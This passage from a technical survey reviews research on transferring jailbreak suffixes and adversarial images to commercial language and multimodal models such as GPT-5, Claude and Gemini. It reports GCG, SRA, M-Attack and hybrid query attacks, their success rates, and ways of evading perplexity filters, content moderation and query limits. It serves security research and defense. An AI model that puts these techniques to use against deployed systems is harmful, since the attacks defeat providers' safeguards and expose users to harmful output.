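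In the same replication, the researchers trained an untuned Llama 2 model to imitate Llama 2 7B Chat, using conversations that contained the chat model's answers. On five sets of harmful requests, the copy gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling. Yet GCG jailbroke the copy within a few steps. The copy had learned to refuse without becoming robust, so an attack that works on an imitation of a target may still fail on the target.

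### Why the two papers disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of targets. Some of the open models in the first paper were very easy to attack. Pythia 12B complied almost every time when the request simply told it to begin by agreeing. The zero rates in the second paper come from preference-trained models. But GPT-3.5 is also preference-trained, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to it, so preference training doesn't reliably prevent transfer. They found little transfer to GPT-4, and they warn that OpenAI may have since patched its models against known suffixes.

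The papers also used different judges to decide what counts as a harmful answer. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists the 29 phrases that the original automatic judge looked for, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". An attack counts as a success if the answer contains none of them. Nonsense or a request for clarification can therefore count as a jailbreak, while full instructions with a note that they are illegal do not. Zou and colleagues describe success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request and say that deciding this may take human judgment.

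Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model that labels answers as harmful or harmless, but this may not have made their figures more accurate. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a comparison of judges with human ratings, in which Llama-Guard agreed with people 67% of the time and the original paper's method 70%. GPT-4 agreed 88% of the time, and a Llama 2 13B model trained specifically for the task 93%.

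The choice of judge can also change a model's baseline compliance rate. In one test by Lian and colleagues, Guanaco 7B complied with 97% of harmful requests without any attack, so a suffix could have added at most three percentage points. Meade and colleagues still found that suffixes had a clear effect on the same model.

The papers differ most in how they count successes. The first emphasizes how often any of several suffixes works. The second reports the average success rate for one suffix and subtracts the rate without a suffix. Applying this stricter rule to the first paper's figures for the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix would lower GPT-4's rate from 46.9% to 21.1% and GPT-3.5's from 86.6% to 45.6%. Counting therefore explains a large part of the gap, but the lowered rates are still far from zero. The second paper's figures are also coarse, because each of its 25 requests moves a rate by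 four points, and its judge saw only the first 64 tokens of each answer.

The two findings are compatible. Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes transfer to closed models. Meade and colleagues showed that a given run of GCG usually doesn't produce a suffix that works on preference-trained open models, but they explicitly don't rule out that such suffixes exist. An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on a typical suffix, while one with a few queries can generate many suffixes locally and test them on the target to find one that works.

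### Similar models share jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict transfer. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge based on GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and counted it as successful on a target if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

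To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal representation of each prompt, the list of numbers that the model computes for it, about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each model, they linked every prompt to the 100 others with the closest representations. If G₁ and G₂ are the two sets of links, the similarity is

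|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

This is the share of all links that the two models have in common. It doesn't depend on how either model handles harmful requests, because all the prompts are harmless.

A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another, and the prediction was better when the models were more similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

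Transfer here means the probability that a jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the surrogate than one that fails. If this probability is high, an attacker can use the surrogate to rank jailbreaks, but even the best ones may rarely succeed. Most of the 33 methods don't produce suffixes by gradient search, so the result covers jailbreaks more generally.

### Making the surrogate more similar

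An attacker can make a surrogate more similar to the target by distillation, which means training it on the target's answers. Angell and colleagues did this with three pairs of open models from different families. They trained the surrogate on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, and mixed in 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. They sent the target no harmful requests during this stage.

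Similarity between Gemma 2 27B, the target, and Qwen 2.5 14B, the surrogate, rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The two models shared about 44 of their 100 nearest prompts before the training and 59 after it. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family barely changed similarity, probably because such models already share much of their training.

Existing jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate worked better on the target when the surrogate had been distilled. New suffixes made with GCG also transferred better from distilled surrogates than from the original ones, at every level of strength tested. To make these suffixes, the researchers first disabled refusal in the surrogate by removing one direction from its internal representations. They recorded its harmful answer to each request and used that answer as the goal of the search on the intact surrogate.

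This experiment supports the kinship explanation more directly than the comparison of GPT with Claude, because the researchers deliberately changed how similar the models were, but they didn't test any closed targets. The imitation of Llama 2 described above also suggests a limit, because a distilled surrogate may lack the robustness of its target.

Like the image surrogates that Papernot and colleagues trained on a target's labels, distillation needs one batch of queries in advance, so it isn't a zero-query attack. The batch here was 52,000 different harmless prompts, but fewer might be enough, because most of the gain in similarity came early in training.

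### Why one suffix can serve many requests

A GCG suffix made for one harmful request often works on others, so the attack doesn't always need a new search for each request, which makes it more useful. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that suffixes made on one model for one request can be universal and transfer to other models.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied why some suffixes work on many more requests than others. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

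A chat model reads the request, then the suffix, and then a few fixed tokens that mark the start of its answer. When the researchers blocked these tokens from receiving information directly from the suffix, the jailbreaks consistently failed. Blocking other routes had much less effect. The researchers also copied what these tokens received in a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then worked.

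To measure a suffix's influence, they used the attention output at the last token before the answer. This is the information that the token receives from the rest of the text in one layer of the network. If Y is the whole output and Yₛ the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

D = ⟨Yₛ, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

The tokens' shares of influence add up to 1. GCG suffixes had about one and a half times the influence of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and they almost eliminated the influence of the harmful request. The suffixes that worked on the most requests also had the most influence.

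Ben-Tov and colleagues then rewarded this influence during the search, which made suffixes up to five times as universal without extra computation. Weakening the influence inside the model at least halved the success of the attacks and did little harm to the model's other abilities. A company that hosts a model could use this defense regardless of the number of queries, since it acts on each input separately.

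These experiments concern different requests to the same model, so they don't establish that suffixes with more influence transfer better between models. But universality does make transfer attacks take less work, because an attacker can add one good suffix to hundreds of unrelated requests.

### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

The commercial models in the 2023 tests are long out of date. Lian and colleagues tested newer ones in 2026, comparing their own method, semantic representation attack (SRA), with earlier jailbreaks. They present all of the results as transfer rates, but two of the methods, PAIR and TAP, use a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly in response to the target's answers.

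| Method | Queries the target to improve the prompt? | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | No | 16.33% | 0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | No | 4.33% | 0% |
| Persuasive rewordings (PAP) | No | 16.00% | 0% |
| Prompts written by another model | No | 22.87% | 0% |
| GCG suffixes from open models | No | 31.33% | 0% |
| PAIR | Yes | 41.00% | 0% |
| TAP | Yes | 43.33% | 0% |
| SRA | Not stated | 44.33% | 1.67% |
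| SRA+ | No, searches on Vicuna 7B | 46.67% | 18.67% |

GPT-4.1 answered 16% of the requests without any attack, so GCG suffixes added 15 percentage points and SRA+ added about 30. Querying the target gave PAIR and TAP a 10-to-12-point advantage over GCG on GPT-4.1 but none on GPT-5. The tests don't cover models that OpenAI has released since.

SRA+ differs from GCG in two ways. It accepts any answer with the desired harmful meaning instead of aiming for one fixed opening, and it builds the suffix from text that the surrogate considers likely. The search adds a chunk c of k tokens only if

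p(c | request and suffix so far) > τ⁻ᵏ

where τ is a threshold, set to 20 in some of the tests. The resulting suffixes look like ordinary continuations of the request. This helps against perplexity filters, which reject text that a language model finds improbable. In a test on four open models with 15 seconds of search time, such a filter cut GCG's success rate to between 1% and 32%, while SRA still succeeded 85% to 99.6% of the time.

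The paper argues that natural text should transfer better because different models treat it similarly, and says a theorem guarantees this. The theorem bounds the difference between two models by a sum of two terms, but the proof defines those terms so that they add up to the largest difference over all allowed prompts. The bound is therefore true by definition and doesn't show that the difference is small. The measured rates are better evidence, and they vary a lot. The best SRA results averaged 99.71% on 26 open models and 18.67% on GPT-5.

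Even the 18.67% may slightly overstate the transfer rate, because it is the best result from four chunk sizes that the researchers compared on GPT-5 itself. The rate was 1.67% with single tokens, and 16.67%, 18.67% and 16.00% with chunks of two, four and eight tokens. An attacker who picked any of the larger sizes in advance would have done almost as well.

The number of attempts could matter much more. Lian and colleagues don't state how many candidate suffixes they sent to GPT-5 for each request. If they sent one, the attacker would still succeed 18.67% of the time against a perfect query-counting defense. But 200 independent candidates that each worked 0.1% of the time would produce nearly the same success rate, and a query limit would then stop almost all of the attacks.

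The rates also depend on more than the model, because the researchers reached GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own content filter. They write that GPT-5 often began a harmful answer before the filter stopped it, and conclude that their prompts had worked on the model itself. But according to the error message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the filter. If the filter blocked the prompt before GPT-5 processed it, those cases don't show how the model would have answered. The zeros in the table may then partly reflect a classifier that screens each request and can stop a transferred jailbreak on the first query.

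## Tests of transferred images on commercial multimodal models

A multimodal model is a language model that also accepts images. It usually contains an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model uses to write its answer. Someone who can control those numbers can therefore control what the model describes. Attackers can't run a commercial model's encoder, but they can download other encoders and alter an image to fool those. In tests from 2026, such images often made GPT, Claude and Gemini models describe a different picture that the attacker had chosen.

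### How the attack alters an image

The attacker starts with a source photograph x and a target photograph t. The aim is a small change δ that leaves x looking much the same to a person but makes open encoders represent it much as they represent t. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced a method called M-Attack, which later attacks build on. It solves

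maximize Σₘ cos( fₘ(crop(x + δ)), fₘ(crop(t)) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fₘ is the m-th open encoder, which represents an image as a single vector, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The limit ε is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The attack takes 300 small steps. At each one it crops the altered image to a random rectangle covering at least half of it, enlarges the crop to full size and computes the gradient on that. Without the cropping, the altered image matches the target more closely on the surrogates but fools commercial models least often, another case of overfitting. Li and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks spread their changes almost evenly over the picture, and that commercial models often described the failed images as "blurry" or "abstract". Cropping instead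 concentrates recognizable pieces of the target in parts of the image.

Later attacks match more than one overall description:

- FOA-Attack comes from Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*. Encoders also describe each small patch of a picture. The attack groups these patch descriptions into a few clusters and pairs the clusters of the altered image with similar ones in the target.
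- PRAF-Attack comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. It aims first at a coarse version of the target, 56 pixels wide, and then at sharper ones. It also matches the encoders' inner layers. One image takes about 109 seconds on a data-center GPU.
- IAU-FOA comes from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It extends FOA-Attack by optimizing on five copies of the image with different brightness and color balance, and it puts less weight on clusters that have no good counterpart in the target.

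### Why a chosen description can transfer

In 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that targeted attacks rarely transferred between the ordinary classifiers they tested, which arranged the wrong labels differently. The image encoders in multimodal models may be much more alike. Many of these models use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, and training on captioned pictures pushes an encoder toward grouping images by subject. If two encoders group images similarly, a change that moves a photograph of a dog toward photographs of a market in one encoder should do much the same in the other.

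Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured this agreement on 1,000 photographs. They recorded the representations in the last five layers of two CLIP encoders and of two open multimodal models, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5. If X and Y hold the representations from two layers, with one row per photograph and the average subtracted, their similarity is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

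where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that both layers arrange the photographs identically, apart from rotation and scale. The surrogates and targets were similar across several late layers, and some inner layers matched better than the final ones. An attack that uses only the final layer misses part of what the models share. The researchers' own method, O-Attack, uses several late layers. With the same three CLIP surrogates, it succeeded on GPT-5.4 77.2% of the time, compared with 29.1% for M-Attack.

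Nobody outside the companies can run this comparison on a closed model, so shared training is a plausible but untested explanation there. Removing one surrogate at a time from M-Attack gives indirect evidence. Without one of the smaller CLIP encoders, success fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Without the largest encoder, success on GPT-4o fell to 66%. The two models apparently resembled different surrogates, although each figure comes from only 100 images.

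### What counts as success

The newer rates are also higher because the goal is looser than matching one label out of 1,000. The closed model describes the altered image and, separately, the target image. A second language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Under its instructions, descriptions with the same general theme score 0.3 to 0.5, and those with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details score 0.5 to 0.7.

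M-Attack's best-known result, a success rate of over 90%, came from 100 images and counted any score above 0.3 as a success. On 1,000 images, the rate for GPT-4o was 86.8% at that threshold, 61.4% at 0.5, 39.9% at 0.7 and 5.6% at 0.9. Li and colleagues also labeled 100 target images by hand with keywords such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the images and every keyword for 13%, so the attack usually transfers something from the target image but rarely the whole scene.

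Later papers adopted the threshold of 0.5. All the tests in this table used a limit of 16.

| Attack | Published | Image pairs | Score needed | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | March 2025 | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-4.5 95%, GPT-4o 95%, o1 94%, Claude 3.7 37% |
| M-Attack, larger test | March 2025 | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-4o 61.4%, Gemini 2.0 44.4%, Claude 3.5 5.5% |
| FOA-Attack | May 2025 | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-4o 75.1%, GPT-4.1 77.3%, Claude 3.5 11.9%, Claude 3.7 15.8% |
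| PRAF-Attack | May 2026 | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4 60.8%, Claude 4.6 69.2%, Claude 4.7 76.5% |
| IAU-FOA | October 2026 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 66.7% on average for five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

Chance agreement between descriptions barely affects these figures. The weakest attack in the October 2026 paper reached a score of 0.5 on at most 0.2% of images for any commercial model. A model's ordinary mistakes inflate many untargeted success rates, but a model that misreads a photograph will hardly ever describe the attacker's target by chance.

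If each altered image needs only one query, a perfect query-counting defense would still leave an attacker with about a two-in-three chance against the five models in the last row. That chance drops considerably under a stricter definition of success. On Claude 4.7, PRAF-Attack's success rate fell from 76.5% at a threshold of 0.5 to 49.6% at 0.7 and 9.5% at 0.9. The 76.5% figure applies to an attacker who only needs the model to report the wrong main subject, while one who needs a particular detail should expect a much lower rate.

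Larger changes to the image also raise the success rate. In the March 2025 test with 100 images, M-Attack's success on GPT-4o was 26% with a limit of 4, 82% with a limit of 8 and 95% with a limit of 16. On Claude 3.5, the rates were 1%, 5% and 29%.

### Cleaning the image first

A company can clean every image before the model processes it, for example by blurring it slightly or compressing it as a JPEG. Cleaning works on each image separately, so it can stop an attack on the first query.

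Jia and colleagues tested cleaning the images in the FOA-Attack paper. After each of three kinds of smoothing, their attack succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 3% to 6% on Claude 3.7. JPEG compression didn't help, with rates of 14% and 22%. But even without cleaning, the attack had succeeded on fewer than one image in six on these models. On GPT-4o, it still succeeded 59% to 72% of the time after smoothing and 75% after JPEG compression, so the low rates on Claude are due more to those two models than to cleaning.

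Tests on later models support this reading. The October 2026 paper tested six image-cleaning methods on six commercial models, using 100 image pairs. IAU-FOA's average success rate was 85.5% without cleaning, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighborhood. The most effective method, a trained network called DISCO, lowered the rate to 58.7%. Cleaning would have stopped up to about a third of the successful attacks. The attacker didn't adapt to the cleaning, and one who did might succeed more often.

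### Do newer models resist better?

An attack's success rate can be lower on a new model because the model is more robust or because the attack is out of date. One way to separate these causes is to run the same attack on several generations of models. Wang and colleagues did this with M-Attack in the PRAF-Attack paper, keeping its original three CLIP surrogates. M-Attack's success rate fell from 68.1% on GPT-4o to 23.0% on GPT-5.4, and from 44.2% on Gemini 2.5 to 27.9% on Gemini 3.1.

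Newer Claude models, by contrast, were more vulnerable to M-Attack. It reached 6.0% on Claude 3.5 and 8.9% on Claude 3.7 in the May 2025 paper, and 44.2% on Claude 4.6 and 52.7% on Claude 4.7 a year later. The two papers used different random target images and slightly different prompts, but their figures for M-Attack on GPT-4o differ by eight points, far too little to explain the rise on Claude. A change of image encoder could explain it, but this is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which encoders these models use.

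The October 2026 paper allows a closer comparison because it used the same 1,000 image pairs on every model. MPCAttack was the strongest earlier attack on average.

| Target model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
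| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

More than half of the transferred images made with IAU-FOA succeed against GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with a quarter for MPCAttack. Both attacks used the same five surrogates and the same perturbation limit, so the difference comes from the method alone. Testing only with MPCAttack, the older attack, would therefore make the model seem much more resistant than it is.

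Some of the differences between model versions were real, though. Both attacks did worse on every version of GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5, with the newer attack losing 8 to 14 points. Claude Opus 5 was slightly harder to fool than Opus 4.8, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to fool than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The companies may not have intended any of these changes, since an encoder that resembles CLIP less would also lower the transfer rate.

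More reasoning doesn't appear to make models more resistant to transferred images. M-Attack succeeded on o1 about as often as on GPT-4o, and Nie and colleagues found that increasing a model's reasoning effort didn't reliably protect it and sometimes strengthened the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the model reasons only in text, after the encoder has misrepresented the picture.

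### A wrong description is not a harmful answer

All the success rates above come from requests to describe an image, and the target images were mostly ordinary scenes from a public photo collection. No model had to break a rule to give the answer the attacker wanted, so these rates can't be compared directly with those for jailbreak suffixes, which count answers that the model should have refused.

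The attack is pointless for a user who only wants the model's response to the target picture, because the user could upload that picture openly. It becomes dangerous when someone else relies on the model's description, and the damage depends on how they use it. For example, a moderation system might approve an image that people would recognize as unsafe. Nie and colleagues report that O-Attack got unsafe images past content moderation.

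An image could also jailbreak the language model, making it comply with a harmful request. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether such images transfer between more than 40 open models. They used gradients to optimize each image against one model or several at once. The images jailbroke the models used to make them but had little or no effect on others. Transfer was no better when the surrogate and the target had the same image encoder.

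The attacks transferred partially only between models that started from identical components and differed slightly in their later training data, or between versions of a single model saved at different points in training. Attacking a larger group of models very similar to the target also raised the success rate considerably.

This result is compatible with success rates of 60% to 80% on closed models because the two attacks have different requirements. Matching a target picture requires only that two encoders represent pictures similarly. A jailbreak image must also push the language model behind the encoder toward compliance, and two language models can respond differently to the same encoder output. The failure to transfer between models with the same encoder fits this explanation. The success rates of the later attacks on descriptions don't measure compliance with harmful requests, so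 they don't refute the finding. The 2024 study tested one family of attacks on open models that are now old, so it doesn't establish that image jailbreaks can't transfer to commercial models.

How well a query-counting defense works depends heavily on the attacker's goal. A limit of one query would do little against an attacker who wants a false description. It might stop almost all attempts by an attacker who needs a jailbreak image and has no model closely related to the target, provided that the 2024 result still holds.

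### Developing an attack with access to the target

The success of an attack that sends one image per attempt can still depend on many earlier queries. Li and colleagues compared step sizes and crop sizes for M-Attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, then used a different step size for Claude 3.5 because it worked better there, raising the success rate on 100 images from 26% to 29%. Crop size had a much larger effect. With small crops, covering 10% to 40% of the image, the success rate was 57% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude 3.5.

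Jia and colleagues likewise chose three of IAU-FOA's settings by comparing results on six commercial models, using 100 pairs. The average success rate ranged from 79.3% to 85.5% depending on one of these settings, the number of patch clusters. In the full test of 1,000 pairs, the final attack averaged 75.0% on the same models. The smaller set was probably easier, since two older attacks also did about ten points better on 100 pairs than on all 1,000. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the researchers overfitted the settings to the tuning pairs.

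The five models tested in August 2026 are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose these settings. IAU-FOA's average was 8.3 points lower on them than on the first six. MPCAttack's average fell by 13.7 points, so the new models were probably harder targets in general, and IAU-FOA's drop need not be due to tuning. PRAF-Attack's results also suggest that access to the target isn't essential. Wang and colleagues chose most of its settings on four open models, and it still succeeded on 69.2% of images for Claude 4.6 and 76.5% for Claude 4.7.

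An attacker who has never queried the target can also benefit from researchers' tuning. The code for M-Attack, FOA-Attack and IAU-FOA is public, so anyone can use the published settings. The success rate on the models that researchers used for tuning is therefore a reasonable estimate of what such an attacker could achieve against those models. For a model released later, the rate on models not used for tuning is a better estimate.

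FOA-Attack begins with three patch clusters and tries again with five "if the attack fails". If the attacker learns of the failure from the closed model, the second attempt is another query with a nearly identical image. On 100 images, three clusters alone gave success rates of 76% on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude 3.5. The second attempt raised these to 81% and 16%. A one-query limit would remove this gain but leave most of the attack's success.

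### What the provider might notice

The tests record only the models' answers, not whether the provider flagged the images, linked the requests or would have banned a customer who kept sending them. In the main comparison of the October 2026 paper, each commercial model received eight altered versions of every source photograph, one for each attack. A stateful defense with a shared store might have matched many of these if the alterations left the photographs similar enough. The high success rates show that the services answered most of the images from the best attacks, but a provider can answer a request and investigate it later.

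A real attacker who sends a single altered photograph would leave less evidence than the researchers did. To detect the attack, the provider would have to recognize the alteration or notice something suspicious about the account that sent it.

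## Experiments that combine a surrogate with queries

An attacker whose transferred input fails still has the surrogate, and can use it to get more out of each later query. Hybrid attacks do this in three ways:

- as a starting point, when the attacker begins the search from the input that failed to transfer instead of from the original
- as a guide, when the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient and uses the target's answers to check each step
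- as a filter, when the attacker makes many candidates, ranks them on the surrogate and sends only the best

A defender can count the queries a hybrid attack makes, but some hybrid attacks on images need three or fewer on average.

### Starting from a failed transfer

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) first made an adversarial example on several surrogates at once and sent it to the target. If it failed, they started a query-based search from it, staying within the perturbation limit around the original photograph. The search used either NES, the gradient estimation method described earlier, or AutoZOOM, which needs only two queries per gradient estimate. The attacker could see all of the target's scores and had to make the target output a label to which it had assigned a very low probability.

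| Target | Transfer rate | Search method | Queries per success from the original | Queries per success for the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST | 62.8% | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | NES | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 |

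On ImageNet, targeted attacks transferred at most 0.2% of the time from any single surrogate and only 3.4% of the time from three together. NES, which queried the target, succeeded on every photograph. A perfect one-query limit would therefore have stopped nearly all of these attacks. However, the test used only 100 photographs, and newer targeted attacks such as L2T transfer far more often.

The hybrid saves queries because some of the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer directly, which takes one query, and the rest give the search a better starting point. For images whose adversarial examples failed to transfer, the better starting point cut the average NES search from 1,632 queries to 934 on CIFAR-10 and from 19,030 to 14,939 on ImageNet. These figures imply that direct transfers account for about two-thirds of the saving on CIFAR-10, while better starting points account for about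 nine-tenths on ImageNet. A surrogate can thus be useful even if its adversarial examples almost never transfer.

However, the surrogate has to resemble the target. In untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, ordinary surrogates saved less than 4% of queries. Adversarially trained surrogates raised the transfer rate from 10.1% to 40.7% and saved 20.5% of queries with AutoZOOM and 32.1% with NES. The savings are smaller than the transfer rate because most queries went to images on which the attack never succeeded. AutoZOOM on its own failed on about 36% of images after 4,000 queries each, and those images took up roughly 84% of all its queries.

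Suya and colleagues also tried retraining the surrogates on the target's outputs from the searches. On MNIST, this raised the transfer rate from 60.6% to 74.7% with AutoZOOM and reduced the number of queries the hybrid needed from 282 to 194. On CIFAR-10, the transfer rate fell from 65.6% to 19.7% and the number of queries rose from 276 to 459. The researchers suspect that the queries were too similar to one another to make good training data. Stateful defenses use the same similarity to detect attacks.

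### Choosing which inputs to attack first

An attacker who needs ten misclassified photographs but doesn't care which ones can save far more queries by choosing the easy ones. Suya and colleagues sorted photographs by how many surrogates the attack had fooled, and then by how few steps it had taken. They sent each adversarial example to the target once, in that order. If they needed more successes, they ran searches on the photographs whose scores from the target were closest to the goal.

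The attacker needed about 20 queries to get the first ten successes against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Sending the same examples in random order required about 101 queries, and running a full search on each photograph before moving to the next required about 24,000.

On ImageNet, the first success took 28 queries, compared with about 15,000 for full searches in random order. Sorting the photographs probably contributed little, because if three of the 100 examples transfer, an attacker who sends them in random order will find the first after about 25 queries on average. The saving came from trying every photograph once before starting any search, and it ended when the direct transfers ran out. Two successes took about 39 queries in total, but five took more than 18,000.

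Until then, every query contains a different photograph, so a detector that looks for near-copies has nothing to match.

### Surrogate gradients as a guide

Suya and colleagues decided against using surrogate gradients during the search because they had found that the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and the target's was close to zero. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) nevertheless used surrogate gradients to build a very efficient attack in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*.

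The two results are compatible because a direction can be almost perpendicular to the true gradient and still be much better than a random one. For a color image of 299 by 299 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.002 with the target's gradient. A surrogate gradient with a similarity of 0.02 would be ten times as informative as that random direction, even though it would look useless on a plot.

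The attack, called GFCS, repeats a short procedure:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image and take a step of fixed length along it.
2. Query the target. If its scores have moved toward an error, keep the step.
3. If they haven't, try the same step in the opposite direction, and then the gradients of any other surrogates.
4. If all of these fail, try random combinations of the surrogate's gradients for different labels until one helps. Then return to the first step.

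With a single ResNet-152 as the surrogate, untargeted attacks needed a median of 6 queries on VGG-16, 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception v3, and at least 98.6% succeeded. Without the random combinations, which the attack falls back on when the surrogate gradients fail, success rates fell to 58.6%, 75.9% and 38.3% respectively. With four surrogates, the gradients alone were enough for 80% to 99% of images.

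### Searching over the weights of 20 surrogates

A search becomes cheaper when there are fewer things to vary. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, introduced BASES, which varies only the importance of each surrogate. For weights w₁ … w₂₀ that add up to 1, the attacker makes the image that minimizes

Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where Lᵢ measures how far surrogate i is from giving the chosen label t. The first image uses equal weights. If it fails, the attacker raises one weight slightly to make a second image and lowers the same weight to make a third. The attacker sends both, keeps the weights that brought the target closer to the chosen label, and moves on to the next surrogate. Even a failed image is therefore a full transfer attempt, since the attacker has already optimized it against all the surrogates.

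The table compares targeted attacks on 1,000 images. With a limit of 16, the first image produced the chosen label on VGG-19 54% of the time, and the success rate reached 96% within 50 queries. TREMBA is an earlier hybrid that trains a network to generate the changes.

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 92 queries, 89.2% | 70 queries, 90.5% | 100 queries, 85.1% |
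| GFCS | 101 queries, 89.1% | 76 queries, 95.2% | 86 queries, 92.9% |
| BASES | 3.0 queries, 95.9% | 1.8 queries, 99.4% | 1.8 queries, 99.7% |

The surrogates included two other VGG models, two other DenseNets and a larger ResNeXt, all closely related to these targets. Cai and colleagues also tested a version for services that return only labels. They ran the search against a stand-in model on their own hardware, saved the sequence of images and sent them to the real target one by one. This fooled five of six targets almost every time. On the sixth, a large vision transformer called ViT-L-16 that was unlike most of the surrogates, the success rate rose from 18% to 63%.

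On Google's commercial image-labeling service, BASES changed the top label for 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries. Any change of the top label counted as a success, so in some cases the new label may have been as reasonable as the old one.

A surrogate that differs too much from the target can mislead the search. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) try to limit this risk in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*. They train a network on surrogates to turn random noise into adversarial changes for any given photograph. During the attack, they keep the network fixed and use the target's answers to adjust only the distribution of the noise.

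The BlackboxBench comparison by Zheng and colleagues also covers 29 query-based attacks, and the strongest ones use surrogates. A hybrid called MCG did best when the target returned scores, and another called CISA did best when the target returned only labels. Most score-based attacks published before 2022 either raised the success rate or reduced the number of queries, but not both. The newer hybrids did both and still worked when the perturbation limit was very small.

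### Filtering candidates for a language model

Attackers usually design jailbreak suffixes to elicit any answer that complies with the request. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, set the harder goal of making the model output an exact harmful string. This is the counterpart of a targeted attack, and it matters when software acts on the model's output, for example by making a payment.

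Their attack modifies greedy coordinate gradient, which shortlists token swaps with a gradient and then tests the shortlist. The shortlisting can run on a surrogate, while the tests run on the target. In the version for commercial models, each step works as follows:

1. Take the best prompt so far and make 8,192 variants, each with one token changed.
2. Compute on the surrogate how likely each variant is to produce the harmful string.
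3. Send the best 32 to the target and read the same probability there.
4. Store the good ones in a list of the 128 best prompts, and begin again.

The researchers compared hybrid and pure transfer attacks on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, trying to make the models produce 574 harmful strings. Prompts optimized on the 13B model and sent to the 7B model never produced the target string. When the 13B model guided the search and the attacker also queried the 7B model, 38.8% of the attacks succeeded. With the 7B model as its own surrogate, 79.1% succeeded, so success depends heavily on the quality of the surrogate.

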